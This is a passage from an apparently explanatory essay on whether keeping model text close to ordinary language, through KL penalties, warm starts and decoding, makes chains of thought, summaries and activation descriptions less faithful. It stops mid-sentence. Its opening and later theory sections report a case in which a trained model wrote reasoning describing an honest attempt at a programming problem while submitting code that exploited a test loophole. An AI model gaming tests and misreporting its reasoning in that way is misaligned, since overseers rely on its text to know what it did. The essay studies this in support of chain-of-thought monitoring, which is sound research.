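# Does keeping a model's explanations close to ordinary language make them less faithful?

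## What it means to hold a model's text close to ordinary language

People who oversee AI systems often work from text the systems write, such as the reasoning a model produces before it answers, summaries of documents, reasons for a decision, and descriptions of a model's internal state. Developers usually keep this text readable by training the model to stay close to the language it learned from human writing. Some researchers now suspect that this closeness makes the text less accurate.

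In a case from early 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained freely available models on hard programming problems whose automatic tests had loopholes (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They described the loopholes in the prompt, told the model not to use them, and stressed that its reasoning had to match its output. In some runs the model wrote out a genuine attempt at the algorithm in its reasoning, then submitted code that used a loophole. This mismatch was more common where training penalised the model for drifting from its original way of writing. That was a tentative observation from a few runs at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. *Preliminary investigation*, a follow-up that UK AISI published in June 2026, found the same difference in repeated runs.

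The general question is whether holding a model's text close to ordinary language makes the text less accurate about whatever it describes.

### Probabilities over texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) write the probability of a text as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For example, a text whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09.

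These numbers come from pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of mostly human writing and adjust it to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting language prior is the set of probabilities the model gives to texts before it has information about what a particular text must report.

Reinforcement learning comes later. The model writes a text, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. In programming and mathematics, the reward often depends only on the final answer, so the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text before the answer, is not scored directly.

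Text written in ordinary language can still be part of the model's computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it writes a token. A long enough calculation therefore has to use the written text as working memory. The tokens could in principle carry a private code, but models mostly use words as people do, which Korbak and colleagues attribute to the "natural language prior" from pretraining.

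Researchers measure how far training has moved a model with the KL divergence. Take a point in a chain of thought where the next word can only be "solve" or "skip". A reference model, meaning the fixed model that training keeps the new one close to, gives "solve" a probability of 0.9 and "skip" 0.1. After some training, the new model gives each word 0.5. For each word, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average using the new probabilities as weights:

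$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

Natural logarithms give a divergence in nats, and 0.51 nats is about 0.74 bits. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero, while a model that always wrote "skip" would have a divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference. The result also depends on the order of the two models. Averaging with the old probabilities as weights, and dividing old by new, gives 0.37 nats. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training that the penalty in reinforcement learning averages over what the trained model writes, while fine-tuning on example texts minimises a divergence that averages over the examples.

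### How developers anchor text

Anchoring is a general term for methods that keep generated text close to a language prior or a reference model. There are five common methods.

- A KL penalty acts on the reward, by subtracting an amount proportional to the divergence from the reference model.
- A warm start acts on the model's parameters before reinforcement learning begins, by fine-tuning them on fluent example texts.
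- A language-model loss acts on the parameters during later training, by adding a term that favours high probability for ordinary text.
- Likelihood-based decoding acts on the choice of words at the moment of writing, by favouring the probable ones.
- A language-consistency reward acts on the reward again, by paying for the share of words in one chosen language.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the KL penalty, in which training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, and β sets the penalty's strength. Implementations usually apply the penalty token by token. They subtract β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the trained model and its log-probability under the reference. With β at 0.1 in the example above, writing "skip" lowers the reward by 0.16 and writing "solve" raises it by 0.06.

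Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier providing the reward. Without the penalty, the model produced strings like "easily easily easily", which the classifier scored as 99.97% positive. The penalty therefore helped protect against a flawed reward. The researchers also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their human raters judged only style.

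*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is the clearest example of the warm start and the language reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the right tags. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning as a warm start and added a reward equal to the fraction of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. Both R1-Zero and R1's first round of reinforcement learning used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with a newer one every 400 steps. A stronger KL penalty therefore cannot explain why R1's reasoning is easier to read.

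The language-model loss often has other purposes. Lambert's example is InstructGPT, whose training objective included the log-probability of pretraining text. OpenAI added this term to recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks. Decoding is the least visible of the five. A sampling temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, so at 0.7 the reference model's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become roughly 0.96 and 0.04. DeepSeek-AI used 0.7 in R1's second round because higher temperatures led to incoherent text.

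It is hard to say how common the KL penalty still is. Lambert reports that two recent Chinese model families, GLM-5 and Kimi, train without one, but UK AISI lists Kimi among the pipelines that include one or an equivalent, and adds that closed labs' practices are not public. Even without the penalty, a model's text is still anchored to ordinary language, because pretraining and any warm start have already shaped it. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to settle on solutions close to where it began.

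### Faithful to what?

Faithfulness is how accurately a text reports what it is about. The word covers three relations that call for different tests.

A summary can be faithful to a source. Ziegler and colleagues told their raters that a summary is bad if it includes information the original lacks, which researchers usually call hallucination. Anyone with both texts can check for it.

A chain of thought or a rationale (a free-text reason given for a prediction) can be faithful to the process behind an answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses faithfulness in this sense, to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly because they cannot fully interpret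 a model's internal computation as reasoning. Experimenters use partial tests instead. UK AISI, for example, counts reasoning as unfaithful when it does not match the output, as when the code uses a loophole that the reasoning never mentions. Such a test catches the omission but would miss a false explanation of why the model chose the loophole.

A description can also be faithful to an internal state, usually an activation, which is the vector of numbers a model holds at one layer and one token. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to put an activation into words and a second to rebuild the activation from those words alone. A good reconstruction is evidence that the description contains information about the activation, but the description can still include false claims,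 which they call confabulation. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, a description may claim that the passage mentions a particular king when it does not.

A single text can be faithful in one sense and unfaithful in another. If a model misreads a contract and reasons openly from the misreading, its text is unfaithful to the contract but may be entirely faithful to the model's own process.

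### Plausible, readable, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly argue that researchers keep confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. Its training rewards explanations that sound like a person's reasons but never compares them with what the model did, so they aren't guaranteed to be faithful. They also imagine a judge reading a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but false account of how the model reached that prediction may be worse than no account.

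Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate faithfulness doesn't help, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness by whether explanations improve users' decisions. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always turn up.

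Anchoring makes text resemble human writing, which probably makes it more plausible, whatever the effect on faithfulness. So when an anchored explanation sounds true to a reader, that is very weak evidence that it is faithful.

Readability, another separate property, is how easily a person or a monitoring model can follow the text. Emmons and colleagues scored chains of thought for readability, which they call legibility, and for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer. They checked the scores by deliberately damaging good chains. Deleting reasoning steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high. Encoding the text as strings of characters, or rewriting it in an invented language, sharply lowered legibility. By their definitions, an illegible text can still receive the top coverage score if an expert could decode it, and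 neither score measures faithfulness.

A reader can learn little about any of these from task accuracy. In the programming case, the code passed its tests and the prose was clear, but the account was false. A model's account of its steps can also be faithful when its answer is wrong.

The same programming task gives an example of each of the four combinations. Here, faithfulness means faithfulness to the process behind the answer. The code uses the loophole in all four examples.

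| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Plain English reasoning announces the plan to use the loophole. | Plain English reasoning describes an honest attempt at the problem. |
| Unreadable | Reasoning in a private code announces the plan to use the loophole. | Reasoning in a private code describes an honest attempt at the problem. |

Training has produced something close to text that is unreadable but informative. In early experiments without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs collapse into garbled text that a human reader could not use, while the second model's reconstruction of the activations from that text kept improving.

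### Two opposing expectations

The language prior may pull a model's text toward what people usually say, whether or not it is true in the case at hand. Most writing about programming problems describes someone trying to solve them. If a model can find a loophole without reasoning about it in words, the reward is the same whatever the chain of thought says. The KL penalty is then the main force on the wording, and it pulls the text back toward describing an attempt to solve the problem. UK AISI proposes this mechanism for its own runs. It predicts the reverse when the loophole takes real reasoning to find, because the reward then depends on the text and should outweigh the penalty.

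The opposing expectation is that ordinary language can easily express the truth. "I will use the loophole" is a normal English sentence, though a rare one in this setting. Drifting away from ordinary language also doesn't help an overseer if nobody can read the resulting text, and R1-Zero's mixed-language reasoning and the garbled activation descriptions show this risk. Korbak and colleagues worry about this drift as developers put more computing power into training with rewards based only on outcomes. They think the natural language prior makes it possible to oversee a model by reading its text.

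Both sides can agree on the size of the penalty for an unusual word. In the "solve" and "skip" example, a model that always chose the rare word would incur a penalty of 2.30 nats, or less than 0.05 units of reward at the β of 0.02 that UK AISI used. The reward for a correct answer is much larger than this penalty when the answer depends on the word, but nothing offsets the penalty when the answer would be the same either way.

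## What the mathematics says about the cost of staying close

Researchers can write down the exact optimal solution for training with a KL penalty and use it to calculate how much reward it takes to make a rare but true sentence common.

### The best solution under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, training looks for a distribution q over texts that maximises

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

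where r(y) is the reward for text y and π_ref is the reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution:

$$q^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each text's reference probability by a factor that grows with the text's reward. The constant Z makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

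The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out. Take any candidate q, write down its KL divergence from q\*, and substitute the formula for q\*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)=\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log Z-\frac{J(q)}{\beta}$$

Since log Z doesn't depend on q, maximising J is the same as minimising the divergence from q\*. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals q\*, so q\* is the only optimum.

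The 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues treats this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For two texts, the constant Z cancels:

$$\frac{q^*(y_1)}{q^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If two texts earn the same reward, the last factor is one, and their relative odds stay where the reference model had them.

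In an invented example, a model can write one of two sentences about something it has done. The reference model writes the true sentence with probability 0.001 and a conventional false one with probability 0.999, and β is 0.02. How often the trained model writes the true sentence depends on how much more reward that sentence receives than the false one.

| Extra reward for the true sentence | Its probability at the optimum |
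|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 0.10 | 13% |
| 0.14 | about 50% |
| 0.20 | 96% |

Raising the true sentence's probability from one in a thousand to one half takes an extra reward of 0.02 × ln 999, or about 0.14, which is small if a correct answer gets a reward of 1. If the true sentence gets no extra reward, its probability stays at one in a thousand however long training runs.

Weakening the penalty wouldn't make the true sentence more likely unless it earned extra reward. With β at 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, an extra reward of 0.007 is enough for even odds, but without it the true sentence still has a probability of 0.001. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make this point about rare correct solutions in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. These solutions stay rare relative to common correct ones at any penalty strength. Periodically replacing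 the reference model, as DeepSeek also did, multiplies the odds by the reward factor again in each round, but equal rewards still leave the odds unchanged.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose fixing this by raising the reward of good but improbable texts by just enough to cancel the reference model's preference. In the invented example, that increase is the same 0.14. Their method requires a way to identify good texts, so it can't be used where nobody can tell the true sentence from the false one.

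### Pass-or-fail rewards

In much training on programming and mathematics, an output either passes or fails. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to passing outputs. In a toy case, the reference model gives five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass. Their probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions as before.

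When β is exactly zero, there is no single optimum. A model that always writes the same passing text gets the same reward as one that spreads its probability over all passing texts. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect true sentences to become more common without the penalty, and removing it could make them disappear. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that the variety of outputs keeps declining without a KL penalty. The penalty stops an option's probability from becoming arbitrarily small, but it lowers training accuracy.

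Real models also can't match the optimum exactly, and Dymetman argues that a small β then favours concentrating on a few passing outputs over preserving the reference model's proportions. He compares two imperfect candidates in the toy case. One passes 93% of the time and is close to the ideal proportions, while the other passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. For any β below about 0.064, the second scores higher. So after real training, a rare sentence may be rarer than the formula predicts, or more common if it is one of the few outputs the model concentrates on.

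### A prior that cannot see the input

The optimum above is for one prompt at a time. Another calculation gives how much information texts can convey about their inputs on average, and the result depends heavily on what the reference model is given as input.

Suppose a model receives an input x, such as a document or an activation, and writes a text y about it. The penalty compares the text with an unconditional prior p(y), a language model that assigns a text the same probability whatever the input. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the input. It is zero when the text is statistically independent of the input.

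Let q(y) be the distribution of the model's texts over all inputs together. For any input and text,

$$\log\frac{q(y|x)}{p(y)}=\log\frac{q(y|x)}{q(y)}+\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Averaging both sides over inputs and texts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)=I(X;Y)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

*ELBO Surgery* (Hoffman and Johnson, 2016) gives this decomposition. The last term is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative, and the text can't convey more information than the average KL divergence from the prior. A penalty that reduces this average therefore lowers the limit on how much information the text can convey.

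Suppose a model has to report which of eight equally likely activities a system is engaged in, using a different sentence for each. A reliable report conveys ln 8, or 2.08 nats, of information. If the prior gives each sentence a probability of 1/8, the average divergence is also 2.08 nats, and all of it is information. If the prior gives each sentence a probability of 0.001, the average divergence is 6.91 nats. The report still conveys 2.08 nats of information, and the other 4.83 nats arise because the sentences, as a group, are unlikely under the prior.

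A developer can avoid that second part by choosing the right prior. Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* that the best prior is the overall distribution of what the model produces, because the extra term is then zero. For text, this suggests fitting the prior to the kind of report overseers need instead of to language in general.

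Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, add a limit from the reader's side:

$$H-D\;\le\; I(X;Y)\;\le\; R$$

H is the uncertainty about the input before reading, D is a reader's average loss when guessing the input from the text, and R is the average divergence from the prior. If training holds R to 1 nat in the example with eight activities, D must be at least 1.08 nats, about as bad as guessing among three equally likely activities.

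Miao and Blunsom (2016) ran into this limit in *Language as a Latent Variable* when they used a pretrained language model as the prior for compressed sentences, and they cut the weight on the KL term to 0.1.

### When the message carries nothing

When the divergence from the prior is zero, the message is independent of the input. Researchers call this posterior collapse because the posterior, the distribution of messages given the input, becomes the same as the prior.

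*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) describes a system whose messages were vectors of numbers rather than words. An encoder network turned each sentence into a vector, and a decoder network rebuilt the sentence from it one word at a time. A KL penalty kept the vectors close to a fixed bell-shaped distribution. In almost every run of the basic version, the encoder produced exactly that distribution for every sentence, so the vectors carried no information about the sentences.

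Bowman and colleagues trace the failure to the decoder, which also received the preceding words of the sentence. It could predict the next word quite well from those words, while the vector was noisy and hard to use early in training. The decoder learned to ignore the vector, and after that almost no training signal reached the encoder. The researchers tried raising the weight on the KL term gradually from zero and withholding some of the preceding words from the decoder. Even with both changes, the vectors carried little information in the standard setting, with a KL term of about 2 nats per sentence. When the decoder received none of the preceding words, the KL term rose to 15 nats.

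A model can produce good output even when its messages have collapsed and carry almost no information. Alemi and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the ideal message carries 0.5 nats of information about each data point. A model with the standard objective reproduced the data almost perfectly, but its messages carried only 0.0002 nats. When the researchers changed the objective to target a divergence of 0.5 nats, the same model reached 0.4999 and recovered the structure of the data.

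The strength of the penalty can determine which of these happens. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), models imitate demonstrations that follow one of four routes through a task, and an internal code records which route to follow. The codes for the four routes form separate clusters at a KL weight of 0.01 but merge into a single cluster at 0.1.

A written explanation runs the same risk when the second model reading it can already guess the answer from the question. A specific explanation then has no advantage over a vague one, and an unconditional penalty pushes the explanation toward whatever people usually write.

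### A reference model that sees the same input

In most reinforcement learning on language models, the reference model receives the same prompt as the trained model, so the penalty is the divergence between two distributions that both depend on that prompt. The penalty is zero when the two distributions match, however much information the text conveys.

In the example with eight activities, suppose the reference model is given the activity and reports it correctly with probability 0.9. A trained model that always reports it correctly has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, and conveys the full 2.08 nats. If the reference model instead nearly always writes a stock phrase and reports the activity with probability 0.001, the trained model's divergence rises to 6.91 nats, although its reports convey the same information.

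The limit on information applies again to anything the reference model isn't given. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) derives it for agents that choose actions, with a default policy as the reference model. If the default policy isn't given the state of the environment, the agent's average divergence from it is an upper limit on the information the agent's actions carry about the state. The same algebra applies to a reference model that is given the prompt but not the activation the text is meant to describe.

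This choice determines where a trade-off can appear. An unconditional prior penalizes every informative statement, even an ordinary truth such as "this passage is about dogs", because the prior does not depend on the passage. If the reference model is given the input, ordinary truths incur almost no penalty, and the penalty falls on statements that model would not have produced.

In summarisation, the penalty for moving away from the reference model can help or harm faithfulness. It protects faithful text from a flawed reward if the reference model already summarises faithfully, but it preserves plausible details that the document lacks if the reference model tends to add them. Pointwise mutual information decoding favours words that are more likely when the model sees the document than when it doesn't.

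### How much ordinary language can carry

A rough count of fluent texts suggests that fluent language is rarely too limited to express the truth.

Entropy per token is the average uncertainty about the next token, given the text so far. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) take the exponential of the total entropy to get an effective number of texts. An entropy of h nats per token corresponds to about e^(100h) texts of 100 tokens.

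In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to score 925 human-written stories from Reddit, and found an entropy of 2.56 nats per token. For text that models write, Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of choices at each token and whose logarithm is the entropy per token. On a story-writing task, the branching factor was 4.05 before any fine-tuning, 2.35 after fine-tuning on examples, and 2.17 after further training on preferences. For reasoning models answering science and mathematics exam questions, it was 1.23.

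| Kind of text | Nats per token | Texts of 100 tokens | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 2.56 | about 10^111 | 369 |
| Stories by a model before fine-tuning | 1.40 | about 10^61 | 202 |
| Stories by a model after preference training | 0.77 | about 10^34 | 112 |
| Exam reasoning by a reasoning model | 0.21 | about 10^9 | 30 |

Picking out one fact from a million takes 20 bits, so even the last row has room for it. These figures are rough. Many of the texts are paraphrases of each other, so there are fewer meanings than texts. Yang and colleagues left out the least likely tokens when sampling, which lowers their numbers. A model's score on human text, by contrast, can only overestimate the true entropy. The entropy also depends on how much text comes before. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) find in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that English text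 keeps getting more predictable with up to about 10,000 characters of context, so a passage late in a long document has fewer ordinary continuations.

Using a text's capacity to carry information lowers the reward. Under an unconditional penalty with β at 0.02, choosing the right one of a thousand equally ordinary sentences takes 6.9 nats and lowers the reward by 0.14. Using the full 256 nats of a 100-token story would lower it by 5.1, which is more than the reward for most tasks. The limit is therefore most likely to matter when a short text has to convey a great deal. An activation with 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits, far more than any paragraph can hold, although a reader may need only a small part of it. Reporting that a program used a loophole takes only one bit, so lack of capacity can't be the reason for leaving it out.

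### Which way the divergence runs

The KL penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, which penalises the model only "in regions where it actually places mass", according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The penalty is large when the model writes something to which the reference model assigns low probability, but very small when it never writes something the reference model occasionally writes.

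In the two-sentence example, a model that always writes the rare true sentence has a divergence of 6.91 nats, while one that never writes it has a divergence of only 0.001 nats. At a β of 0.02, the smaller divergence lowers the reward by 0.00002. Even a slight reward advantage for the conventional sentence would outweigh that penalty and make the true sentence rarer still.

Fine-tuning on example texts uses the forward divergence instead. If one example in a thousand contains the true sentence, a model that gives it zero probability has an infinite loss. In practice, this also protects the sentence only weakly, because lowering its probability to one in a million adds only 0.006 nats to the loss.

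GX-Chen and colleagues show that when a KL divergence serves as a penalty on reward, the optimal output for the trained model depends on the rewards, the reference probabilities and β together. Textbooks often distinguish reverse KL from forward KL by calling it "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on one common kind of text. That description can mislead here, because a forward penalty can also have an optimum concentrated on one kind of text. For a true sentence that earns no extra reward, the reference probability matters most.

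Two other kinds of anchoring, warm starts and likelihood-based decoding, change the starting odds directly. A warm start usually produces the model that later serves as the reference. If one in five of its examples is truthful, the extra reward needed for even odds falls from 0.14 to 0.03. With likelihood-based decoding at a temperature of 0.7, a word that has a probability of 0.001 against a single alternative appears about once in 19,000 times.

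### When the theory predicts a cost

A penalty for diverging from a reference model that sees the same input should make text less accurate only if the truth is improbable under the reference model and no part of the reward depends on stating it. If the reference model's output is usually true, staying close to it improves accuracy. Even a modest reward for stating the truth outweighs the penalty at typical values of β.

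The first condition needs care when applied to a chain of thought, because the penalty covers the reasoning and the answer together. When the reward depends only on the answer, every chain of thought that leads to the same answer has the same reward factor. At the optimum, the reasoning that accompanies a given answer therefore has the same distribution as in the reference model. This means a true account that is very rare overall can still be common among the outputs that earn the reward.

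In an invented example, a model can pass a programming problem only by using a loophole. The reference model announces the loophole with probability 0.001, and then writes the loophole code 90% of the time. Otherwise it describes an honest attempt. If the loophole is easy to use by accident, the model might still write the loophole code after 1% of those descriptions. The probability of passing is then 0.0009 with the loophole announced and 0.00999 without, so after training only 8% of passing outputs announce it. If the loophole takes planning, the code might follow only one in 100,000 descriptions of an honest attempt, so 99% of passing outputs announce the loophole.

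This matches the pattern UK AISI proposed, in which the mismatch appears with easy loopholes and disappears with hard ones. But the formula doesn't explain why UK AISI saw more of the mismatch with the penalty than without it. The 8% is the reference model's rate and would be the same for any small positive β. With no penalty, the optimum could be any mixture of passing outputs. The difference UK AISI saw has to come from the path training takes, which only experiments can show.

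## Summarization experiments: when likely words replace true ones

Summaries are the easiest place to test this, because people can check them against the source and mark every word it doesn't support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from the company Vectara, adds the practical reason that researchers already have plenty of summaries with hallucinations marked. However, these experiments only test faithfulness to a source, not to the process that produced the text.

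### Hallucination in one-sentence news summaries

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people mark the unsupported words in summaries of BBC articles. The articles came from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 articles that uses the journalist's opening sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. The researchers took 500 articles and five summaries of each, four from systems they had trained and one from the journalist. Three annotators marked each summary, which counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

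Even by that strict count, between 73.1% and 79.3% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination. The same was true of 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, because an opening sentence often includes facts the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but more than 90% of what the systems added from outside the article was wrong. One system, given an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, wrote about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith".

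These systems were small and the rates are out of date, but the results still show the harm that bad training examples can do. Fine-tuning on XSum trains a model to include details from outside the article, and the model then supplies ones that sound right.

General knowledge of language seems to have helped a little. Two of the systems had similar architectures, but one started from random parameters and the other from parameters pretrained on ordinary text. The pretrained system's summaries were faithful 26.9% of the time, against 20.7% for the other. Including summaries that were unfaithful but true raises the figures to 34.7% and 25.3%. This suggests that a language prior doesn't always pull text away from its source.

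### Looking for the prior in individual words

A language prior could still explain particular errors. In *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) suggest that a model that has often seen the phrase "green leaves" may write it about an article on red maple leaves. They built a score from this idea, using a separate summarization model to measure how much the probability of each important word in the summary drops, on average, when the relevant parts of the article are hidden.

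In the paper's example, the article says that Tiger Woods practised at Augusta on Monday, and the summary calls him "the American". Hiding the relevant text lowers the probability of "Monday" by 0.63 and of "Augusta" by 0.41, but that of "American" by only 0.03. Woods is American, but the article doesn't say so. Across a set of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the score correlated at 0.59 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier measure. On XSum the correlation was only 0.24, so the prior's influence on a word is a weak guide there to whether the article supports it.

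An obvious next step is to subtract the prior while the model is writing. That is the method of van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They suspected that a summarizer falls back on common words when it is unsure what comes next, so they measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities at the words Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked. For a model trained only on XSum, the average entropy was 4.20 at the first token of a hallucination and 3.69 at supported tokens. For BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on XSum, the figures were 3.12 and 2.39. (An appendix table swaps the two models' names and gives 3.81 in place of 3.69, but entropy is still higher where hallucinations begin.)

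This evidence is weaker than it looks because the marked words came from the journalists' summaries, not the models' own. When a journalist adds a fact that isn't in the article, any model should be uncertain, because the fact can't be predicted from the article.

The method scores each candidate token $y_t$ as follows, where x is the article and $y_{<t}$ is the summary so far:

$$\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{H\ge\tau\}\,\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

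The first term is the usual log-probability. The second comes from a separate language model that is not given the article. This second term applies only when the entropy H reaches a threshold τ, and λ sets its weight. When λ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the article.

Suppose a summarizer gives "warning" a probability of 0.30 and "forecast" 0.25, while the language model without the article gives them 0.20 and 0.02. Ordinary decoding picks "warning". With λ at 0.13, about the value the researchers chose for the model trained only on XSum, "warning" scores −0.99 and "forecast" −0.88. "Forecast" is picked instead because the article made it far more likely than it would otherwise have been.

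Subtracting the whole prior would overcorrect. A stray word with a probability of 0.001 given the article and 0.00001 without it would score higher than both, because the article makes it a hundred times more likely. When van der Poel and colleagues used the full subtraction at every token, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the journalist's summary, fell by 3.13%. They therefore apply the correction only when the model is uncertain.

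The results were mixed. FACTScore and FactCC are automatic classifiers that estimate how well the article supports a summary. Higher scores are better on every measure here.

| | XSum-only model, ordinary | XSum-only model, corrected | BART, ordinary | BART, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTScore | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| FactCC | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.232 | 0.227 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.252 | 0.249 | 0.372 | 0.372 |

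The researchers put more trust in FACTScore, whose classifier was trained on XSum, than in FactCC, whose classifier was trained on other news summaries. They had no human raters to check which was more accurate. They also report that the correction lowered the scores of words at the start of a hallucination more than those of supported words. But they measured this on the same 500 annotated summaries they had used to choose λ and τ, and they had chosen those values partly to produce that effect. One of their examples counts against the correction. The article is about a drunk driver who killed a man on a motorbike, but the corrected summary from the XSum-only model says the crash killed a couple.

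A later test found almost no effect. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the method with BART on 11,333 articles. AlignScore, another automatic measure of support, was 60.09 with the correction and 60.02 without it. They then gave both models a few keywords from the article, so that the correction would subtract what is typical of the topic instead of what is typical of English. This raised the score to 60.78, which they call a modest gain. They also found that heavily penalizing a topic's usual words can push the model into vague phrasing.

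### Likely given the article, or likely anyway

Choosing less likely words makes summaries worse, though it might be expected to help if likely words cause hallucinations. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of choosing words from the same BART models. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. Beam search keeps several promising partial summaries (ten in this study) and returns the most probable summary it finds. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Human raters checked 200 summaries from each of two news datasets.

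| Summaries with no factual error | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| Nucleus sampling | 32.0% | 81.5% |

Random sampling did worst on both because a small chance of error on each word adds up over a summary. If each word drawn has a 2% chance of being unsupported, about a third of 20-word summaries will contain at least one.

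This fits with the earlier findings once the probability is split into two parts:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(y)+\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

A summary's score is the sum of two parts. The first is how likely the text would be without the article, and the second is how much the article raises that likelihood. Beam search and greedy decoding favour text with a high total. When the model has processed the article well, the second part has more influence on the choice of words, and the likeliest summary is usually one the article supports. When the article gives little guidance, the first part determines the choice, and the model writes what articles of that kind usually say.

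Even then, likelihood is only a rough guide to faithfulness. As Wan and colleagues kept more candidates in the beam search, the most faithful candidate improved clearly by automatic measures, but the most probable one hardly improved. Adding a faithfulness score to the search, computed by completing each partial summary, raised the share of XSum summaries without errors from 43.5% to 56.5%.

Another method, context-aware decoding, subtracts the prior much more forcefully. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run one model twice, with the document and without it, and choose words from

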